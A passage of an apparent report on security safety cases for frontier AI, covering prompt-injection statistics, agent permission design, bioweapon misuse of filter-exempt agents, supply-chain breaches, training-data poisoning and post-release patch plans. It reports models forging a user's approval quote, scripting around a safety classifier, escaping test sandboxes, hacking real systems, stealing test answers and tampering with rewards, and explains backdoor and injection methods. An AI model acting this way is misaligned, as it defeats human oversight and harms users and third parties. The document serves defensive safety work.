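If a prompt injection succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 0.08% rate that Opus 4.8 reached with auto mode, 1,000 attempts would give about a 55% chance. An attacker can make 1,000 attempts in a minute by sending the same email to 1,000 people.

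Real attempts aren't independent, so a formula that assumes they are can greatly overstate an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

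The browser tests show the same pattern. The first two columns of figures below come from Anthropic's cards, and the last gives the formula's result for ten attempts per scenario.

| Model, without safeguards | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | about 126 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 41 |
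| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | about 26 |

Successes cluster because some tasks are easy to hijack, and an attack that works once on such a task will often work again, while nothing the testers try works on others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario is 63% in the first case but only 1% in the second.

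This helps the developer only if the attacker is given a random scenario. An attacker who can choose will look for the weak one and keep using it. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

Attempts on different users are linked too, because the users share a model. If one email hijacks one inbox assistant, it will probably hijack many others set up the same way. A 1% average success rate across 1,000 users might mean ten hijacked assistants most days, or none for 99 days and then all 1,000 on the hundredth. Those two patterns need very different defences, and the average alone can't distinguish them. The FDA asks device manufacturers for a separate analysis of attacks that harm many patients at once, and the developer of a widely used agent needs one for the same reason.

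A safety case should report the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It should also describe what would happen if one attack worked on every user on the same day.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The simplest protection is to give the agent less access. An attacker who hijacks an inbox assistant can steal invoices only if the assistant can both read them and send something out. If the assistant can draft replies but the user has to send them, the theft becomes much harder. But the designer also has to look for less obvious ways out. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web address, which can carry stolen text to whoever owns the site. Anthropic points out that browser agents are particularly exposed because they can do many things, including filling in forms and downloading files.

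Another protection is to require a person's approval for risky actions. This works only if the model can't produce the approval itself. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model got past a check that required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. It did so by inventing a quotation from the user. Such behaviour was rare, at less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and no attacker was involved. But an attacker who hijacked an agent could ask it to do the same. Approval should go straight from the person to the tool, through a channel that the model can't write to.

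People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many of them. An engineer who approves 60 harmless changes a day may well approve a harmful one too. Auto mode, now the default in Anthropic's coding product, uses a classifier to make many of these decisions. A classifier doesn't become less accurate as it handles more requests, but an attacker can practise getting past it.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode independently, because one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. The design is sensible, but the claim that the layers fail independently needs evidence, since one well-written attack might get past both. A layer can also be unavailable when it is needed. During an outage of the classifier, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages and saved it for reuse.

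The most thorough protection is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to record the amount on a supplier's latest invoice. The system could work as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request, and writes a fixed plan to find the email, read the amount and enter it in the accounts.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
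3. An ordinary program checks that the answer is a number below a set limit, then carries out the plan.

Text planted in the invoice could make the second model return the wrong amount. It couldn't make the system forward the inbox, because forwarding isn't in the plan and the second model can't add it. A reviewer can check this by reading the program, without guessing what attackers will write.

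The drawback is that many useful tasks don't have a fixed plan. If the user says "sort out whatever this customer needs", the agent can't decide what to do until it has read the customer's email. Customers buy agents largely to avoid specifying every step, and each of these protections takes away some of that freedom. That loss probably isn't worth accepting for an agent that sorts holiday photos, but for the agent in the chemical plant, a narrow design is much easier to defend than a low attack success rate.

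### Dividing the argument between developer and deployer

The customer that deploys an agent, such as a hospital, bank or small software firm, decides what the agent can read and do. The model's developer can't see every customer's settings, but it has evidence they lack about how often attacks succeed.

| | Model developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it can supply | Success rates for each kind of agent and attacker | A list of what the agent can read, change and send |
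| Protections it controls | Training, probes, action classifiers | Access limits, approvals, spending caps |
| What it has to tell the other | Which safeguards the rates assume, and which models may answer | High-risk uses, and attacks that got through |
| What it can't claim alone | That a hijacked agent will do little harm | That the model resists new attacks |

The developer can write its part as a conditional claim, for example that the model is suitable for agents that can't move more than $1,000 without a person's approval. Each deployer then has to show that its agent meets the condition, much as a railway has to show that an installation meets the conditions in a supplier's generic safety case. The condition needs to be specific enough to check. A condition such as "configure permissions carefully" is too vague for the deployer to test, and it lets the developer blame the deployer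 for failures.

The most likely mistake is for a deployer to rely on a figure that doesn't apply to its own system. Anthropic's 0% figures are for one of its own browser products with auto mode switched on. A firm that builds its own agent on the same model may have different safeguards and may give the agent tools that no one tested. Fable 5.1 also has a fallback, so a deployer that chose it for its resistance to injection may get many answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

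A developer that also builds the agent has to supply both columns, including for agents that its own employees use. If an internal coding agent reads outside web pages and can reach the servers holding the model weights, an attacker might be able to steal the weights through it, so the security case for theft should also cover the agent's access.

Deployers don't yet have much to help them manage agents' permissions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to identify the most important work in AI security. Frameworks for managing and auditing what agents may do came third, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI and better sharing of information about incidents. Some of the authors work for companies that would profit from the recommendations, including one that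 sells tools for overseeing agents, so RAND put the paper through independent review. The ranking summarizes opinion, but it suggests that people in the field don't consider the problem of permissions solved.

### Hijacking an agent that is exempt from the filters

Limits on access work less well when the model's output is itself harmful. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its biological filters, and an agent working for one of them may share that exemption. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could plant instructions where the agent would read them, have it work on the problem, and collect the answers.

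In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered this possibility for exempt agents with broad internet access and judged it extremely unlikely to give anyone meaningful help with a biological weapon. Part of its argument, which rud.is summarises, is economic:

1. Anyone who could make hijacked agents do sustained work would have free use of an expensive model.
2. Agents doing ordinary work are easier targets than exempt ones, and there are far more of them.
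3. If such a scheme were practical, somebody would therefore have built one for profit.
4. Nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale.
5. Therefore the practical barriers are probably prohibitive, for weapons work as well.

This is a reasonable kind of argument, and Anthropic presents the absence of known schemes only as some evidence. Its strength depends on how likely we would be to know of a scheme if the method were practical. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the method is practical. If there is a 90% chance that we would know of a scheme for a practical method, the absence of known schemes reduces that 20% to about 2%. If there is only a 30% chance that we would know of one, the absence reduces it to about 15%.

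The first good reason to prefer the lower figure is that thieves who want free use of a model have easier ways to get it. Rud.is reports that Anthropic has already seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them. A thief with a working key does not need to hijack anything. This reason does not apply to a would-be weapon maker, because an ordinary stolen account still has the filters.

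The two schemes also need very different numbers of answers. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, stealing $10,000 worth of use would take two million answers of that length. Even if the thief could resell the answers at ten times that price, making $10,000 would take 200,000 of them. The novice in the earlier example needed 200. A method that worked only a few times a day before somebody noticed would therefore be useless as a business but might be enough for a weapons project.

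Anthropic would mainly reply that serious help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, which gives Anthropic time to notice. Thezvi disputes the premise, arguing that a group might be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single exchange could help substantially. Nobody has published evidence that settles this. If thezvi is right, the comparison with commercial schemes is of very little use, because no business could operate with only a single answer.

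Anthropic might also fail to notice a small hijacking scheme. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran all the traffic from its human-feedback contractors, about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, without the biological filters that block harmful exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But it took 11 months to discover that a major safeguard was off, so the fact that it hasn't seen a small hijacking scheme is weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

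The argument will also get weaker with time. It relies on what criminals have built so far, while agents with wide access are still fairly new. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) observed that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If so, criminals may build schemes next year that weren't worth the effort last year.

The conclusion may still be right. There are few exempt agents, outsiders don't know where they are, and an attacker would have to get the answers back without the user noticing. These facts support the conclusion better than the absence of criminal schemes does, and Anthropic can check at least the first by counting the exempt agents. It could also make the attack harder by suspending an agent's exemption once the agent has read anything from the open web, or by limiting exempt agents to a list of approved sites. Either restriction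 would irritate vetted biologists, who want agents largely for reading new papers.

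## Arguing that suppliers and components have not been compromised

The arguments about theft and prompt injection assume that the developer is running the model it trained, behind the filter it tested, and that its test scores are accurate. An attacker who compromises a supplier may be able to change any of these without breaking into the developer's own systems. A safety case therefore needs an integrity claim, which states that nobody has altered the model, its safeguards or the evidence about them.

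No developer can prove that every supplier and component it relies on is uncompromised, because its suppliers have suppliers too. The developer has to work out which compromises would invalidate a safety claim, collect evidence about those, and design its systems so that other compromised components can do little damage.

### What a frontier model depends on

Several of the claims in this table come from the earlier example of a model whose output filter blocks help with biological weapons.

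| Dependency | What an attacker might do | Safety claim this would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Hide code in a library that the developer's servers load | The filter on the servers works like the one the testers tried |
| Training data | Plant documents that teach the model a hidden response | The model behaves in use as it did in tests |
| Outside models | Tamper with a model that the developer builds on, or uses to produce training data or grade answers | The model has inherited no hidden behaviour, and its grades are right |
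| Chips | Alter the hardware or its firmware | Nobody can read the weights while the model is running |
| Cloud hosts | Bribe a technician, or replace files | The weights on the servers are the ones the testers evaluated |
| Data-labelling contractors | Submit dishonest ratings, or misuse their access | Only vetted people can use the model without its filters |
| Outside evaluators | Falsify results, or lose control of a model under test | The test scores are accurate, and testing harms nobody |

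The developer's own earlier models need the same scrutiny as outside models. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. The routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers in its August risk report include, according to thezvi, a model leaving backdoors in code and a model poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic's April risk update on Mythos Preview also mentions a model altering the results of safety research. Anthropic is mainly worried about a model doing these things unprompted, but an outsider who hijacked a coding agent could try to cause the same harms.

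Chips are the hardest of these dependencies to check. Some recent data-centre chips can produce a signed report of the firmware they are running, which helps to detect later tampering. But the maker supplies the signing key, so the report is little use against someone who has compromised the maker. Few criminal groups could do that, so a safety case that covers only such groups can reasonably state as an assumption that the chip maker has not been compromised, and explain why. That assumption is not reasonable in a case that covers leading states.

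### The Mercor breach and the access to Mythos Preview

In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that the code was found and removed within hours, but that the library is typically downloaded millions of times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) later estimated that the attack had reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

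One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A second criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

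BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces the attack back to Trivy, a tool that programmers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. TeamPCP compromised Trivy and obtained the credential needed to publish new versions of the LiteLLM library. This exposed Mercor, a recruiter that held information about several leading developers' projects.

If the thieves learned only how those developers train their models, the loss was commercial and didn't defeat any safety claim. However, press reports connect the stolen data to an incident that defeated a safety claim.

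Anthropic's August risk report describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web adds that the version available to them ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and ended it within 90 minutes.

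*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the contractor as a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models.

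These are probably two accounts of the same event. Both place the access in a vendor's systems rather than Anthropic's. The dates also fit, since The Next Web dates the announcement to 7 April and the story broke about two weeks later. Someone paid to rate a model's answers could be described as either a data labeller or an evaluator. The two explanations of how the group got in are also compatible, because a person with a key still has to know which model to ask for.

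The Mercor link is the least certain part because it depends on Bloomberg's source. The source's screenshots and live demonstration are good evidence that the group had access, but they don't show how it found the model. Anthropic's account, as summarised by The Next Web and rud.is, explains the access without Mercor.

Whether or not the Mercor leak contributed, the claim that only authorised people could use Mythos Preview failed at a supplier, and Anthropic's own monitoring did not reveal this. If the leak did contribute, then a breach that seemed to matter only commercially in March helped undermine a safety claim in April. After a breach at a supplier, a developer should therefore ask what someone could do by combining the stolen information with access they already have.

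### Poisoned training data

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can create one by planting training documents that pair the trigger with the behaviour. The model then acts normally in every test that omits the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If so, attacks would become less practical as models grow, because developers train larger models on more data.

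Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more data, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

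Adding 250 documents to the training data was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, but adding 100 was not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoored models produced normal text until the trigger appeared.

In two further sets of experiments, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The second set is closest to a safety case. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so they would have passed an ordinary refusal test.

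The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. A more complicated behaviour, such as hiding flaws in code, might take more documents. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had planted it. The gibberish models did not go through the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

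The study undermines one argument a developer might use, that outsiders control too small a fraction of the training data to matter. The developer would instead need to argue about the number of planted documents, which it can't count by sampling. If the largest model's training set held 155 million documents and 250 were poisoned, a random check of 10,000 would include a poisoned one only about 1.6% of the time. Software can scan every document, but only for patterns somebody has thought of, and it would catch gibberish far more easily than a sensible-looking article.

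Guessing the trigger is no easier. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. At a million prompts a second, testers would need about four years to try them all.

No developer appears to have confirmed finding a backdoor that an attacker planted in one of its leading models. Tests easily miss backdoors, so this is weak evidence that there are none. Anthropic's disclosures since the study concern accidents, but they bear on whether a developer would notice an attack. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks from which models learn by trial and error. It reports that it flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use, and that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

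Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. This shows that a supplier of training tasks could cause harm without planting a secret trigger, by writing tasks that are easiest to solve by cheating. But 80 such tasks hidden among thousands of good ones might not have the same effect, because the experiment concentrated training on the bad tasks.

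A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training also failed repeatedly, and some test material leaked in, according to The Next Web's account of a review by Claude that Anthropic published with its August report. A developer that struggles to exclude material it has already identified can't be very confident that it has excluded material planted by an attacker.

Souly and colleagues note that attackers could also infiltrate the contractors that supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web. Anthropic has conceded that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

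Because tests are so weak here, the case should rely more on limiting what a backdoor could achieve. A developer can cap how much training data any one website or contractor supplies, and record where each document came from so it can remove a bad source later. It can also keep some safeguards outside the model. A trigger that switches off the model's refusals would not necessarily switch off a separate output filter trained on different data. If the model and filter learned from the same web pages, one set of planted documents might affect both.

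### Tampered safeguards and tests

Suppose the output filter uses an open-source library to divide text into pieces before checking it. An attacker takes over the library and adds code that makes the filter approve any answer containing a certain string. The developer builds the filter with the new version and signs the result. The signature check in the earlier filter case doesn't detect the tampering, because the developer signed the tampered code. The regular test requests don't detect it either, because the answers to them don't contain the string.

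A simple precaution is to wait a week before installing new versions of outside software. This would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only hours. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the developer needs a faster route for those, with a person reading the changes. It doesn't protect against malicious code that stays dormant for months.

The software that runs and scores the tests is just as vulnerable. The developer can check this software by using it to test a model whose results the developer already knows. If a version of the model with its refusals removed answers most dangerous questions, but the software reports that it answers almost none, something is wrong with the software. A careful attacker might falsify only the new model's scores, so a second team should repeat some of the tests with tools it has assembled separately.

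In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by models that were being tested. These incidents show that a lot can go wrong with a test environment even when no outsider attacks it, and that a developer's claims can depend on a supplier's work.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) examines hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about gave them access. Anthropic found six test runs in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one run, the model carried out a supply-chain attack by publishing a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

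The review had missed some transcripts. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January in an exercise built by the same firm. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar had criticised the company for taking about three months to notice the earliest incident then known, but it had taken about seven months to notice the January one.

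Anthropic also changed its July diagnosis that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. A supplier's mistake had opened a route to the internet, but Anthropic couldn't attribute all the harm to the supplier.

At OpenAI, the models did break out of their test environment, which let them install software packages only through a third-party program that OpenAI hosted itself (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Checking the configuration before each run would probably have caught Anthropic's problem, but it would not have caught OpenAI's, because the flaw was in the program that enforced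 the isolation.

The stolen answers also matter for the evidence in a safety case. A model that finds the answers to a hacking test scores too high, which is a fairly safe error if the developer wants to show that the model is weak. But a model that obtained the scoring rules for a test of honesty or refusal could look safer than it is.

Many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so a compromise there could have reached their products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company verified its software images and published packages as clean. For public models and datasets, it reports only that the company found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker claim. A developer that recorded the fingerprints of its downloads before July could determine whether its own copies were affected by comparing those fingerprints with the current files.

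AI agents may make supply-chain attacks more common. In an AISI exercise described on rud.is, testers deliberately gave models internet access and ran a single challenge 122 times. In ten runs, models acted against real targets without permission, and the most serious action was an attempt to insert hidden code into an open-source project.

### Component lists and signatures

Medical device makers in the United States have to supply an SBOM, and a developer could prepare a similar list for a model. It would need to cover more than software:

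- the model's name and version, and a fingerprint of each file of weights
- any base model it started from, and any models that produced its training data or graded its answers
- each dataset, with its source, collection date and filtering
- the code and libraries that trained the model and now run it
- the filters and other safeguards, which are often models with training data of their own
- the test software and the firms that ran the tests
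- who signed each item.

Two widely used SBOM formats can hold much of this. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI systems and datasets in 2024. Government work is less settled. In August 2025, CISA published a draft update of the minimum contents of an SBOM, but the fields it proposed adding, such as a fingerprint and a licence for each component, were for software in general. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries have also been working on a common approach to component lists for AI.

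The fingerprint in such a list is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that hash. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that signs all of a model's files together. If the servers check the signature every time they load the model, the developer has good evidence that they are running the weights its testers evaluated.

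A signature shows who approved a file, but not that the file is safe. TeamPCP published its versions of LiteLLM with the project's genuine credential, so a component list would have recorded the correct name, version and publisher. The list would still have been useful the next day, when companies needed to know whether they had installed those versions.

Training data is harder to represent. An entry such as "web pages collected in March" can be accurate and complete even if the collection contains 250 poisoned documents. A reviewer also can't confirm that the listed data produced the weights without repeating the training, which would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights. A developer that uses an outside model over the internet has no file to fingerprint, and the supplier may change the model without notice.

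A detailed list would also help an attacker choose a target, so the full version belongs in the confidential security case.

### What would support the claim, and how far down to look

Set at OC3, RAND's class for criminal syndicates and insiders, an integrity argument might look like this:

- Integrity claim: attackers up to OC3 have not used a supplier to alter the model, its safeguards or its test results in a way that defeats the top claim.
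  - Claim A: the developer is running the components it chose.
    - Evidence: a component list, and signatures that the servers check whenever they load a file.
  - Claim B: the software that handles the weights, filter and tests contains no harmful changes.
    - Evidence: a waiting period, a review of the code, and a record of what the software does on an isolated network.
  - Claim C: a backdoor in the model would not get an attacker past the other safeguards.
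    - Evidence: separate training data for the filter, and an exercise in which one team plants a backdoor and another tries to exploit it.
  - Claim D: the test results are accurate.
    - Evidence: checks against known results, repeat tests by a second team, and proof that each test environment was sealed.

A safety case that covers only criminals should still address supply-chain attacks. The NPSA puts corrupting a product in the supply chain at the highest level of its scale of attackers, that of states, but TeamPCP, a criminal group, did it to one of the most widely used libraries in AI.

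Much of the evidence for Claim D would come from practices that Anthropic now asks of outside firms that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before every evaluation, the firms should confirm that the environment is sealed and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision. They should check that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task as intended may look for a way outside it. Instructions should set limits, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor should stop any run that goes beyond its limits. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. A reviewer should ask for records of these checks, since a contract that requires the checks shows only that the evaluator promised to do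 them.

How far down the chain the argument should go is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 20 suppliers, each of those has 20 of its own, and each of those has 20 more. That makes 8,420 organisations. If each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.999⁸⁴²⁰ ≈ 99.98%

In practice, suppliers share some of their own suppliers, so the total number is smaller, but a compromise of a shared supplier would affect many others at once. A developer shouldn't claim that nobody in its supply chain has been compromised, but it can claim that a compromise several steps away would not reach anything the top claim depends on.

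The depth of the investigation should therefore depend on what a component can do, not on how many contracts separate it from the developer. A small library four steps down the chain needs close examination if it runs on the servers that hold the weights, while a direct supplier of payroll software may need none. No AI developer could reasonably have examined the vulnerability scanner behind a library used by its recruiter, but Anthropic could have limited a contractor's login to the models that the contractor was supposed to rate. That would have protected Mythos Preview whichever account of the April access is right.

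Some powerful dependencies can't be fully inspected, because a developer can't take apart every chip or read all of its model's training data. If the safety case covers attacks by states, it should record these dependencies as residual risks. For the most dangerous models, the developer could also run the model and its output filter on chips from different makers, so that one compromised maker could not disable both.

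## Keeping the case valid after release

The arguments about theft, prompt injection and suppliers rest mostly on evidence that the developer gathers before release, and much of that evidence soon goes out of date. The developer therefore needs to commit, before release, to a patch plan that sets out how, and how fast, it will detect, fix and disclose flaws after release.

### Why security evidence expires quickly

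A test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers learn. This happened when Gray Swan introduced its longer-trained attacker.

The system around a model also changes. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was more valuable to thieves, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

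AI models are also getting better at carrying out attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that signatories of an August letter on AI and cyber defence expected models to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months. Defenders also benefit from better AI. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met a goal in October of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. A developer can rerun such a system after every change to a filter, while a human team might need weeks.

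A safety case should give each piece of security evidence an expiry condition. A red-team result might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as a model much better at hacking becomes available.

### When the cryptography fails

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

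Safety cases depend on cryptography in several places. In the filter example, the servers check a digital signature before they load the filter. If an attacker could forge that signature, the servers would accept an altered filter, and the claim that they run the tested filter would no longer be supported, even if the model had not changed.

Encryption also protects weights moving between data centres. Someone who records a transfer and later breaks the encryption could recover a copy of the weights. Switching to a better algorithm protects future transfers but not the recorded one.

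Outsiders can't yet tell whether the December findings make either attack possible. A developer can still list every claim that relies on cryptography, along with the algorithm it depends on, to know immediately which claims to re-examine after an announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to the post-quantum standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Until a system has switched, its safety case should record the weakness as a residual risk. The developer can reduce that risk by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

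Newer algorithms can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems, but it is a good reason to build systems that let engineers replace one algorithm without redesigning the rest.

### A patch plan, threat by threat

The times in this example are illustrative.

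| Threat | What the developer watches | Trigger | Who decides, and how fast | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Agents' actions, customer reports | One confirmed hijack that moves data or money | On-call engineer, 1 hour | Withdraw a tool, filter the text, retrain the model, redesign the agent |
| New jailbreak | Red-team results, bug reports, public forums | A method that works on most dangerous questions | Head of safeguards, 24 hours | Update the filter, restrict risky topics to vetted users |
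| Stolen account or key | Unusual use, leaked keys | Credible signs that an outsider is using it | Automatic, minutes | Revoke and replace the key, check what it reached |
| Compromised component | Supplier warnings, network traffic | Malicious code in an installed version | Head of security, 4 hours | Replace the component and every key it could read |
| Broken cryptography | Research, government notices | A practical attack on an algorithm that a claim uses | Head of security, 24 hours | Add a second signature, change the algorithm |
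| Weight theft | Access to weight files, outgoing traffic | One unexplained access or large upload | Automatic block, seconds; chief executive, 24 hours | Limit further loss, warn others |

Filtering a known attack is usually the fastest of these fixes and the easiest to evade. Retraining can cover more variants, but it takes longer and may change how the model behaves elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat other tests. Withdrawing a tool works regardless of how the attacker words the instruction. Anthropic's 2024 plans for handling jailbreaks included adjusting the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules as a stopgap when the company couldn't patch immediately.

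The developer should remove the malicious component and then rebuild the affected machines from clean copies before issuing new keys, because malicious code that is still running can steal the new keys too. Going back to an older version of the component is quick but may bring back a flaw that the newer version fixed.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends deciding in advance which responses are automatic and who may order the others. It considers automatic responses suited to harm that is fast or irreversible, such as the copying of model weights. People have to handle events that no trigger covers. The paper also describes Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

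A developer could let its on-call engineers withdraw a tool but allow only the risk owner to restore it. Vaccine trials work somewhat like this. O'Brien and colleagues explain that a company or its independent safety board can pause a trial after a participant falls ill, but the board investigates and regulators review its recommendation before the trial resumes.

Deadlines should depend on how quickly an attack does harm. The FDA's 60-day target for device fixes would be far too slow for an email that can hijack thousands of agents in an hour. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of a flaw puts no limit on how long the flaw goes unnoticed. Anthropic could have kept a promise to act within 30 days of discovery and still left its biological filters off contractor traffic for 11 months. The plan therefore also needs a target for how quickly flaws are detected, and drills to test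 it. A manager could switch off the filter on one test account and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice.

### Timeline for a hijacked agent

Suppose 40,000 people use an inbox assistant. An attacker's emails make it leak text from users' invoices by opening addresses on the attacker's site.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Monitoring flags 60 assistants that have opened the same unfamiliar site. The system automatically stops them from opening web addresses. |
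| Hour 1 | The on-call engineer reproduces the attack and withdraws web access from all 40,000 assistants, which can still sort emails and draft replies. |
| Hour 4 | Logs show that 35 assistants leaked invoices and two leaked passwords. The developer alerts those users and helps the two replace their passwords. |
| Day 1 | A new filter blocks the known emails. Testers get a reworded version past it, so web access stays off. |
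| Day 2 | The developer warns other companies that build agents on the same model. |
| Day 6 | Engineers change the assistant so that it can open only addresses the user has approved. |
| Day 9 | Testers who adapt their attacks to the new design fail to get data out. The developer restores web access for 1% of users. |
| Day 12 | The developer restores it for everyone. |
| Day 14 | The risk owner signs a revised safety case that includes the approval rule and the new tests. |

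The first hour matters most. If the emails were reaching 200 more inboxes an hour, waiting 16 hours for a senior manager would expose another 3,200 users. The filter was quick, but it didn't justify restoring web access because the developer had no reason to think it would stop the next version of the attack. The approval rule justified restoring access because it limits what a hijacked assistant can do.

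### Timeline for suspected weight theft

The developer can't patch a stolen copy, so after a theft the plan can only limit further losses and help other people prepare.

Early detection is therefore especially valuable. In 2024, Anthropic planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. In this timeline, an intruder opens one on a server that also holds a two-terabyte model.

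| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The system locks the account that opened the decoy and blocks all outgoing traffic except checked answers to customers. |
| Hour 1 | The account's owner denies opening the file. The head of security declares a suspected theft, preserves the logs, and stops internal agents and transfers of newer models. |
| Hour 6 | Investigators find how the intruder got in, rebuild the affected machines and replace their keys. |
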